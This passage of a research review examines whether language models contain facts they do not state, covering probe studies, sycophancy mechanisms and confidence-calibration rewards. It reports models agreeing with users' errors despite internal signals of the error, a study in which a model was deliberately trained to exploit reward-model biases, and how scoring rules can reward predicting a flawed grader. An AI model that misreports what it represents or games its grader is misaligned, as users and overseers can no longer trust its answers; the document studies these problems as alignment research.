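Only four of the ten heads were the same when the user objected without suggesting an alternative, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of the heads strongly encoded the correct answer after the objection, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. That would be closer to a misreport, since the correct answer is present while the model moves away from it. But the model had just given the correct answer in these conversations, so the heads may have encoded its previous answer rather than the truth. Repeating the test with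 conversations that began with a wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether the model registers the user's error

Pandey argues more directly that models misreport what they represent. Pandey ranks attention heads by how much their outputs differ between prompts in which the user states a wrong answer and prompts in which the user states the right one. A second ranking compares ordinary true and false statements. Across the twelve models, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

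The same heads can carry different signals, so Pandey also compared the directions in which they write. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions for users' factual errors and ordinary false statements had a similarity between 0.43 and 0.81, so they overlap substantially but not completely. Agreement on contested opinions, which have no factual answer, used many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly unrelated to the factual one, with a similarity below 0.14.

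When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed about the same (69% before, 70% after). When Chen and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified, sycophancy fell. The two results are compatible if Pandey's heads carry an error signal that helps the model resist the user, while Chen and colleagues' heads carry the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that Pandey's method finds heads that reflect truthfulness rather than opinion.

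This is good evidence that the models register users' errors on average. It is weaker evidence that they register an error and still agree with it, because the method compares kinds of prompt regardless of how the model answers. Gemma-2-2B did not agree with 72% of the wrong opinions, and the average signal could come mainly from those cases. A more direct test would measure the signal only in conversations where the model agreed with the wrong opinion.

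Training against sycophancy seems to change the signal less than it changes behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer post-training, did so 3.5% of the time. The share of top heads in common fell only from 79% to 71%. Pandey also used DPO on two smaller models, which reduced sycophancy by 93% in one and 46% in the other. The AUROC of a probe trained on sycophancy prompts and used to recognise false statements changed by less than 0.03. The problem in these models was apparently more a weak connection between the error signal and the answer than a lack of facts.

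### When measures of belief disagree

The main objection to all these studies is that neutral prompts, output probabilities and probes can lead to different conclusions about what a model believes. For example, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, chose questions on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answer a probability above 80%, and trained a probe to read that answer from the final layer. When a user then insisted on a wrong answer, the model gave in on 44% of the questions and stayed correct on the other 56%, but the probe identified the correct answer on only 35.5%.

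Therefore, on at least a fifth of the questions, the model was still right while the probe indicated something else. It is more likely that the probe worked badly on a kind of conversation absent from its training data than that the model believed a falsehood and happened to report the truth.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also showed the model arguments from three other language models, all for the same wrong answer. The model then switched to that answer on 76% of the questions, and the probe's accuracy fell to 19%, below the 25% expected by chance. They interpret this as evidence that the correct answer was replaced, not just that its signal weakened. However, they read the activations immediately before the answer letter, where a probe may detect what the model is about to output instead of what it represents as true. Such a probe would point to the wrong answer under any of the three explanations.

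Output probabilities have a related weakness. *Machine Bullshit* measures belief through the model's multiple-choice answers, which RLHF might change along with its sales talk. Different ways of training and testing a probe can also lead to opposite conclusions. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary factual truth were close to chance on sycophantic answers, whereas Pandey's sycophancy probes detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in a fourth.

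The objection matters less for ignorance, because researchers can often rule ignorance out without a probe. They can put the fact in the prompt, as Liang and colleagues did, or keep only questions that the model reliably answers when asked alone. Many sycophantic errors clearly do not come from missing information. Preference training cannot be the only cause of these contradictions, since Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models gave in at least as often as their fine-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

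It is much harder to tell whether the model is misreporting what it represents or whether the representation itself has changed, because that depends on the activations during the false answer. Current evidence suggests that a user's stated opinion changes which answer the model retrieves, while the activations contain, on average, some signal that the user is wrong. Nobody has yet shown how often that signal is present in the conversations where the model agrees with the user's error.

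### A model trained to please reward models

Even a clear case of misreporting would not show why the model does it. The model may have learned separate habits, such as agreeing with opinions and sounding confident, or the more general policy of predicting what the grader will reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model at Anthropic to follow the general policy.

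The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents, including news articles and paper abstracts, that described the biases as real. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the biases, and held out the other five.

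The model also learned to exploit the five held-out biases, though no example or reward had encouraged this. It also responded to biases that were first described to it in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor unnecessary code blocks. When asked about an unrelated article on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. It exploited such biases more often when the article attributed them to reward models rather than to other groups, such as mathematicians, so it was not merely following any preference mentioned in the prompt.

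Marks and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary RLHF, after which a model may only repeat the kinds of behaviour it was rewarded for. Such a model wouldn't be expected to start using code blocks after reading about a new bias. Their experiment shows that a language model can learn the general objective of exploiting the grader's errors and apply it to new cases. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces this objective, because they gave the model documents explicitly describing the errors and then rewarded it for exploiting nearly all of them. Without the documents, the model exploited the held-out and newly introduced biases much less.

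They also ran the news-article test on Claude 3.5 Haiku after Anthropic's normal post-training but before any of this special training. Its tendency to favour reward models' preferences over those of other groups was close to zero. It was still close to zero after the model had read the documents but before it had been rewarded for acting on them.

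## What internal states contain that answers do not show

The models in the last section gave false answers because a user pushed for them or a reward favoured them. Models also answer plain questions wrongly without such pressure, and some of these wrong answers conflict with information in the models' activations. How much training can help depends on how hard that information is to recover. Rewards on answers can probably elicit it if rephrasing the question is enough to recover it, but they may not if only a probe can.

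### Two early methods for reading truth from activations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model has to track whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a statement that this is a misconception from the past, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets.

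To test this, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the statements by filling templates from tables, using a value from another row for the false ones, so that hydrogen got the atomic number 34. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, two models from Meta, and trained a small neural network to classify each statement as true or false from the activations at one layer. They trained the network on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it classified 71% of statements correctly for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. They also gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it about each statement. OPT tended to favour the word "true" whatever the statement, so they counted a response as "true" only if it favoured that word more than average. Scored this way, OPT's answers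 were little better than chance.

Azaria and Mitchell suggest three reasons why a model may write a false statement even though its activations register the error afterwards. None involves a grader or a user. First, the model writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 wrongly went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet. Second, the model may split the right answer's probability among several wordings. If three correct wordings have 20% each and one wrong answer has 30%, the wrong answer is the most probable single option, even though the correct wordings total 60%. Third, models usually pick tokens partly at random.

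According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier failed on negated statements when trained only on affirmative ones.

A classifier trained on human labels may also learn to reproduce human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels by relying on logical consistency. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and answers it both ways, which gives one statement ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". Exactly one of them is true. The researchers record the model's activations for both and remove the average difference between "Yes" and "No" statements, so that a classifier can't succeed by detecting the word. They then train a linear classifier that gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and minimise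 the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it would allow the classifier to answer 0.5 every time. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term is there to discourage this. The loss is 0 + 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0 + 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 for 0.9 and 0.9.

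The main objection is that properties other than truth also satisfy this formula. Suppose a classifier gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and does the reverse for every other question. Its loss is zero, the same as a perfect truth classifier's. If every prompt contains a user's opinion, a classifier that detects which answer the user favours also has zero loss. The formula also doesn't distinguish true from false, since reversing all the probabilities of a perfect classifier leaves the loss at zero.

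What the method finds therefore depends on which properties stand out in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Truth may well be prominent in plain factual questions, but that is much less certain in conversations with opinionated users, where developers would most want to use the method. Azaria and Mitchell also note that the method needs training data on the same topic as the test and improved accuracy by only about 4% over asking the model.

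### Levels of access

Before concluding that a model is withholding information, researchers should try to get it by easier methods than a probe. The table lists the options from easiest to hardest.

| Level | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Asks the question once | The model names Canberra |
| Many samples | Asks repeatedly and compares the answers | It usually names Sydney but sometimes Canberra |
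| Output probabilities | Compares the probabilities of possible answers, including ones that never appear | It never names Canberra, but gives it a higher probability than any city except Sydney |
| Follow-up or light training | Asks the model to check an answer, shows it worked examples or fine-tunes it briefly | It names Sydney, but answers "no" when asked whether Sydney is right |
| Probe only | Trains a classifier on the activations | Nothing else has produced Canberra, but a probe ranks it above Sydney |

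Information at every level except the last, "probe only", can be elicited through the model's behaviour. Classifying information as "probe only" is always provisional, since someone may later find a question that elicits it.

### Correct answers that never appear

*Inside-Out* measured nearly all of these levels on the same questions. Gekhman and colleagues chose about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, each with a single, hard-to-guess answer. For each question, they generated one answer from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B by always choosing the most probable token, and sampled 1,000 more from each model. Another language model compared each answer with the reference answer. The table shows how often different ways of choosing a final answer gave a correct one, averaged over the three models.

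| Way of choosing the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2 |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3 |
| Sample that a probe scores highest | 23.7 |
| The same, with the correct answer added if it never appeared | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3 |

At least one sample was correct for 44% of questions, twice the rate for a single answer. But sampling enough names will sometimes produce the right one by luck, and neither the most common sample nor the most probable one was correct much more often than the single answer. A correct sample alone therefore doesn't show that the model contains information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

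Gekhman and colleagues measure this with the ranking definition of knowledge given earlier. For a question q and a scoring function S,

K(q) = share of pairs (a, b) with S(q, a) > S(q, b)

where a is any correct answer and b any plausible wrong one. K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one. It resembles AUROC, except that it compares answers to the same question. A classifier tested on separate statements can do well by detecting that the model is unsure, and being unsure of a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one.

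The three external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model responds "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the activations for the question and answer together. The probe was trained on separate questions, mostly ones that the model had answered correctly.

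One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The answers' probabilities ranked three pairs correctly. P(True) ranked five correctly but tied Volvo Buses with BMW Group, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. Gemma had never produced "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, in 1,000 attempts.

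The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that no sample was correct in any wording and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

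A single perfect ranking is weak evidence when there are few wrong answers. In the Volvo example, random scores would put both correct answers first one time in 15. The average gaps are harder to attribute to luck, since all 12 were statistically significant. But the probe had another advantage, because it was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions while the external scores had no training. A classifier trained on the same labels but limited to output probabilities would have been a fairer comparison and might have narrowed the gap. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tested only three.

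Even so, this is some of the best evidence that models contain facts they don't state. It also shows a limit of sampling. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, while adding the correct answers missing from the samples would have raised it by nearly 11. Methods such as GRPO would almost never reward an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts.

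### A model that always answers yes

In other cases the information is much easier to find than it seems. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, to answer YES or NO to whether a proposed conclusion followed from a list of premises. Of 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half contained one change that made them invalid, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly 50% of the time.

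A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data. By the standards of most earlier work, this would count as strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

They then looked at the model's final scores for the two possible answers. A language model computes a score called a logit for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the margin is

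m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers YES if the margin m is above zero. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 cases, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). If two valid conclusions had margins of 4 and 3.5 and two invalid ones had margins of 2.5 and 2, the model would answer YES to all four, although a threshold of 3 would separate them perfectly.

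Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They fitted the threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. They knew that half of the conclusions were valid, so they could also place the threshold at the median margin, which gave the same result without labels. Showing the model four worked examples also raised accuracy to about 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero but left the order of the conclusions largely unchanged, so they seem to have worked mainly by correcting the same offset. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90%.

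Larger Qwen3 models did not have this problem.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 but remained statistically significant. On the 82 problems the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time.

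When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with the probe can help explain why. If the margin ranks the cases well, the threshold is wrong, and changing that one number can fix the answers. If the probe does well but the margin is at chance, the information exists but doesn't reach the output, and recovering it requires access to the activations. If both are near chance, there is probably nothing to recover. Villuri and colleagues checked this with a task in which an ant makes several moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. On long routes, both the margin (0.54) and the probe (0.58) were close to chance. On short routes, which the model could partly follow, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

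Moving the threshold could not fix every failure. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. The model had apparently attached the letters to the wrong meanings.

The probe's figure also overstates how much logical reasoning the small model did. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. On conclusions that swapped two roles but kept the same words, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. These cases are better evidence that the model had worked out whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

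The small base model already had the bias towards YES, so preference training did not create it. Ordinary rewards might remove it, because rewarding correct answers favours any change that lowers the margin on invalid conclusions. But the model would first have to answer NO occasionally, and with such large margins, sampling would rarely produce that answer.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their experiments support this for judging short logical arguments, but the conclusion does not carry over easily to *Inside-Out*, where K depends only on how the answers to a question rank. A wrong threshold adds roughly the same amount to every score, which can't change that ranking. Such an offset doesn't explain Azaria and Mitchell's gap either, because Azaria and Mitchell had already corrected for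 OPT's preference for "true". Villuri and colleagues agree more closely with *Inside-Out* on the value of asking a model to check an answer. P(True), which is closely related to the YES-NO margin, was the best external score in every test in *Inside-Out*.

### Uncertainty that never reaches the text

Output probabilities can also show that material is unfamiliar to a model when its text does not. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The model had no fine-tuning or preference training, so its behaviour came only from learning to predict text.

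Researchers measured a model's perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens of a text and high when it gives them low probability. They wrote 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that added an invented action to a real event. One mixed description says that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination of 1057, which is true, and then presented the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. Few of the real descriptions appeared word for word in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them.

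But the model did not hedge more when it knew less. Phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of" appeared in 8.3% of its responses to familiar questions and 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones. In classical texts, an official may say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, and the model had learned this phrase as a polite opening. The researchers call the difference between the two rates suggestive, because it comes from seven checkpoints of a single training run. The evidence is clearer that hedging did not trend upward during training, while the gap in perplexity grew. None of the eight models, which covered three languages, hedged in line with its knowledge, although the two smallest Japanese models did not distinguish real from invented history in the first place.

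The perplexity gap is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct ranking of answers. An account of a poet who presents the art of flying contains unusual combinations of words, so a model may assign it low probability without representing it as false. The gap would still be a usable warning sign, but the model's text did not convey it.

Chen, Lian and colleagues argue that models need an explicit training signal, such as RLHF, before they will admit ignorance, but they did not add such training to test this. Preference training is probably not the only way, since supervised fine-tuning on the "I don't know" labels described earlier worked. Chen, Lian and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to state well-calibrated levels of confidence and suggested that this worked because the pretrained model already represented its uncertainty. If so, the information was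 accessible after light training, even though the model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated before it.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

To supervise training, probes must work on text that the model writes itself, but the early results came mostly from statements that researchers had written. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's figures, but objected that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one that a zebra gets around by flying. They replaced the false statements with ones that had low perplexity under the model, and dropped facts that the model seemed not to know. With Llama 2, probe accuracy at the best layer fell from about 83% to between 74% and 77%.

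They then had the models write the statements. Llama 2 and OPT answered each trivia question ten times, and the researchers kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged at most 59% accuracy, not far above chance.

This test was unusually hard because correct and incorrect answers came from the same questions, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising difficult questions. Servedio and colleagues took a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knew the fact but sometimes failed to produce it. But a model guessing between two candidates would also be right half the time, and its activations would contain nothing for a probe to find. Both models were also old and small by 2025. *Inside-Out* did find a signal within questions in newer models, after training its probe mostly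 on facts the models knew. So this test doesn't show that models lack such information, but 83% accuracy on template sentences is weak evidence of how well a probe will perform on a model's own answers.

Probes can also appear to work because they detect something visible in the text. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using ten simple features of the answer, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness for the 4B model with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models usually failed by writing fragments, which are obvious without access to the models' activations.

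Difficulty is another confounder. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B as it worked through mathematics problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, while a baseline that combined length with the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59. But half the problems were easy, and the model solved 85% of those, against 32% of the hard ones. Predicting success from that division alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each half, the probe's early AUROC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. The probe therefore detected more than the division into easy and hard, but much of its overall success could have come from separating the two groups.

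Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested both alternatives on a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. Its task was to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. Kirin read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only responses that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

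A separate language model, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens of text, scored 0.770. With that model, the activations were not needed to predict correctness. But this depended on how responses were labeled: when Kirin judged each response by its first final answer instead of its last, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

On a second, harder set of questions, the token probabilities and simple facts about each question, such as the length of the proof, gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe alone gave 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no improvement. Kirin then compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, but a simple classifier based on the words in the text did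 so in 75%. Both may have been detecting how soon a response reached its answer, because the wrong response got there sooner in most pairs and the probe did little better than chance on the others. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same comparison was inconclusive.

These controls show that a high AUROC is not enough to establish hidden knowledge, though activations may still be useful for predicting errors. Researchers should compare a probe with classifiers trained on the same labels but given only the question, the visible answer or the output probabilities. The same applies to probes that score individual tokens for hallucination.

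### What models can report about themselves

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probing a model's activations with asking the model directly, on a task unrelated to truth. The task was to classify each user request by whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as a booking does. Linear probes on four models, using activations from just before the response, got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests. The same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words.

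The probes had learned from 1,600 labeled requests, while the models had four examples in the prompt. Some categories also followed conventions that would be hard to learn from four examples, such as counting "Find a hotel" as a request that changes nothing, even though the user probably meant to book one. The comparison therefore shows that the relevant distinctions are easy to learn from the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the models could not report them after similar training.

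In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example whether their response to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better, even though both were trained on the same kind of evidence, which suggests that it drew on information about itself that the records did not contain. The advantage appeared on simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones.

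Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and it almost never reported an injected thought when none had been injected. So some of its reports depended on its internal state, but they did not do so reliably.

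Noticing an artificial and fairly strong disturbance is also different from reporting that an answer is probably wrong, and a model might do one without the other. Kirin makes a related point about the looped model. A probe could read signs of an error in its activations, but nothing showed that the model itself had access to them, so this was not introspection in Lindsey's sense.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

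A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The information may be a by-product of earlier computation and have no effect on the answer, much as a computer's heat reveals how hard it is working without affecting the result. A probe can also combine weak signals from thousands of numbers in a way that no part of the model does.

To find out whether the information affects the answers, researchers have to change it and observe what the model says. They can add the probe's direction to the activations, remove it, or use activation patching. If the answers become more truthful when researchers strengthen the direction and less truthful when they remove it, the direction affects what the model says. Pandey did this kind of experiment by switching off heads in Gemma-2-2B, and the results suggest that the error signal was helping to prevent sycophancy.

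*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a well-known positive result. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to find activations associated with truthful answers in a fine-tuned LLaMA model, then held those activations at high values. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from about a third to 65%. This is good evidence that the activations influence truthfulness and that the model could give better answers without learning new facts, but it doesn't establish exactly what the activations represent. The intervention might work by making the model more cautious in general, which would help on questions designed to attract popular errors. Tests on questions where the bold answer is correct would help show whether this is the case.

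In Kirin's experiments, by contrast, pushing the looped model's activations along directions found by probes did not improve its answers, and neither did giving it more loops on questions that the probe marked as hard. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, which is informative, although pushing its needle does not fill the tank. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, direction or strength. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model can use whatever a probe can read.

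Villuri and colleagues found that changing the threshold was enough to change the answers, which shows that the information reached the output. A probe alone cannot establish that. Because they did not change any activations, they cannot say which computations produced the bias towards YES.

A reward based on a probe only requires the probe to read the information in the model's activations correctly. For the model to state that information, those activations must also be able to influence its answer, and if they can't, training has to create that connection. Distillation is an attempt to create it by training the model to state the confidence that a probe reads at the end of its answer.

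## Rewarding stated confidence with scoring rules

A reward on text can also help create that connection without a probe. The model states a confidence with each answer, someone checks the answer, and the reward depends on how well the confidence matched the outcome. The reward is computed only from the text and the truth, but the confidence that scores best depends on the model's own uncertainty.

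### Why the real probability scores best

Suppose that, given everything the model represents, its answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence c. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, is the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. The loss is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

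p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the squared term is zero only when c = p, so the average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

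The squaring is essential. If the loss were the plain gap between confidence and outcome, then for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected loss would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. The model would then do best to claim certainty about any answer that was more likely right than wrong.

The Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing the answers it knows from its guesses. The earlier model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 with a 20% chance of success. If it states 68% every time, it is perfectly calibrated and has an expected loss of 0.218. If it states 100% for the answers it knows and 20% for its guesses, it is still perfectly calibrated, but the loss falls to 0.064. Training therefore favours any change that connects the stated number to an internal signal separating knowledge from guesses.

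### When the check is wrong

The formula rewards a model for stating the probability that the grader will mark its answer right, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then passes with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the best confidence to state is 0.8. The average penalty for stating 0.8 is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for stating the honest 0.6. Even for an answer that is certainly wrong, the best confidence to state is 0.5.

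If every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, a developer can correct for the grader's errors. The best confidence to state is (1 + p)/2, which keeps the answers in the right order, and anyone who knows the grader's error rate can work back to p. This fails if the model can predict which wrong answers will pass. The model then scores best by stating 100% for a misconception that the grader shares, even if it gives the misconception only a 10% chance of being true, and a lower figure for a correct answer that the grader might doubt. The scoring rule still rewards the policy of predicting the grader, which now includes stating a confidence.

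### Adding a Brier term to correctness

The Brier score has another weakness when it is the whole reward. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero loses nothing, whereas a serious attempt with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore adds the Brier term to an ordinary reward for correctness. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

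R = a − (c − a)²

and its expected value is p² − (c − p)². The best confidence is still p, and the reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The absurd answer earns 0 and the serious attempt earns 0.36. The researchers call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, would not work here. Its penalty is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, with no upper limit. For an answer with an honest confidence of 60%, the average penalty would be 0.67, more than the average reward of 0.6 for correctness, so the absurd answer would score higher. Giving correctness more weight would fix this case, but the problem would remain for answers with a low enough chance of being right.

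The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. The model reasoned about a question, answered it, analysed its own uncertainty and stated a confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA and require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, but the researchers left one or both of the needed paragraphs out of two thirds of the prompts. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a second 7B model that they fine-tuned to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

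| Method | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Other tasks, accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The average probability of the tokens in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above that of RLCR's stated confidence. So this model's outputs already contained a useful signal that its stated confidence did not express. RLCR produced a stated confidence of about the same quality, but lowered accuracy by roughly one point.

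The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis.

On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. But its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the separate classifier did (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78). A short supervised stage on 500 written analyses of uncertainty closed this gap but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

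The HotpotQA result probably overstates how well the model learned to judge its own knowledge. The model could lower its confidence by noticing that a paragraph was missing from the prompt.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* uses a coarser reward that doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as in the Artificial Analysis index.

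With GRPO, the same reward can make abstention more or less likely. If ten responses to a question include two right answers, seven wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.5 and the abstention becomes more likely. If seven are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.5 and the abstention becomes less likely. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. The table gives percentages of all questions, so the "wrong" percentage is not the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports.

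| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
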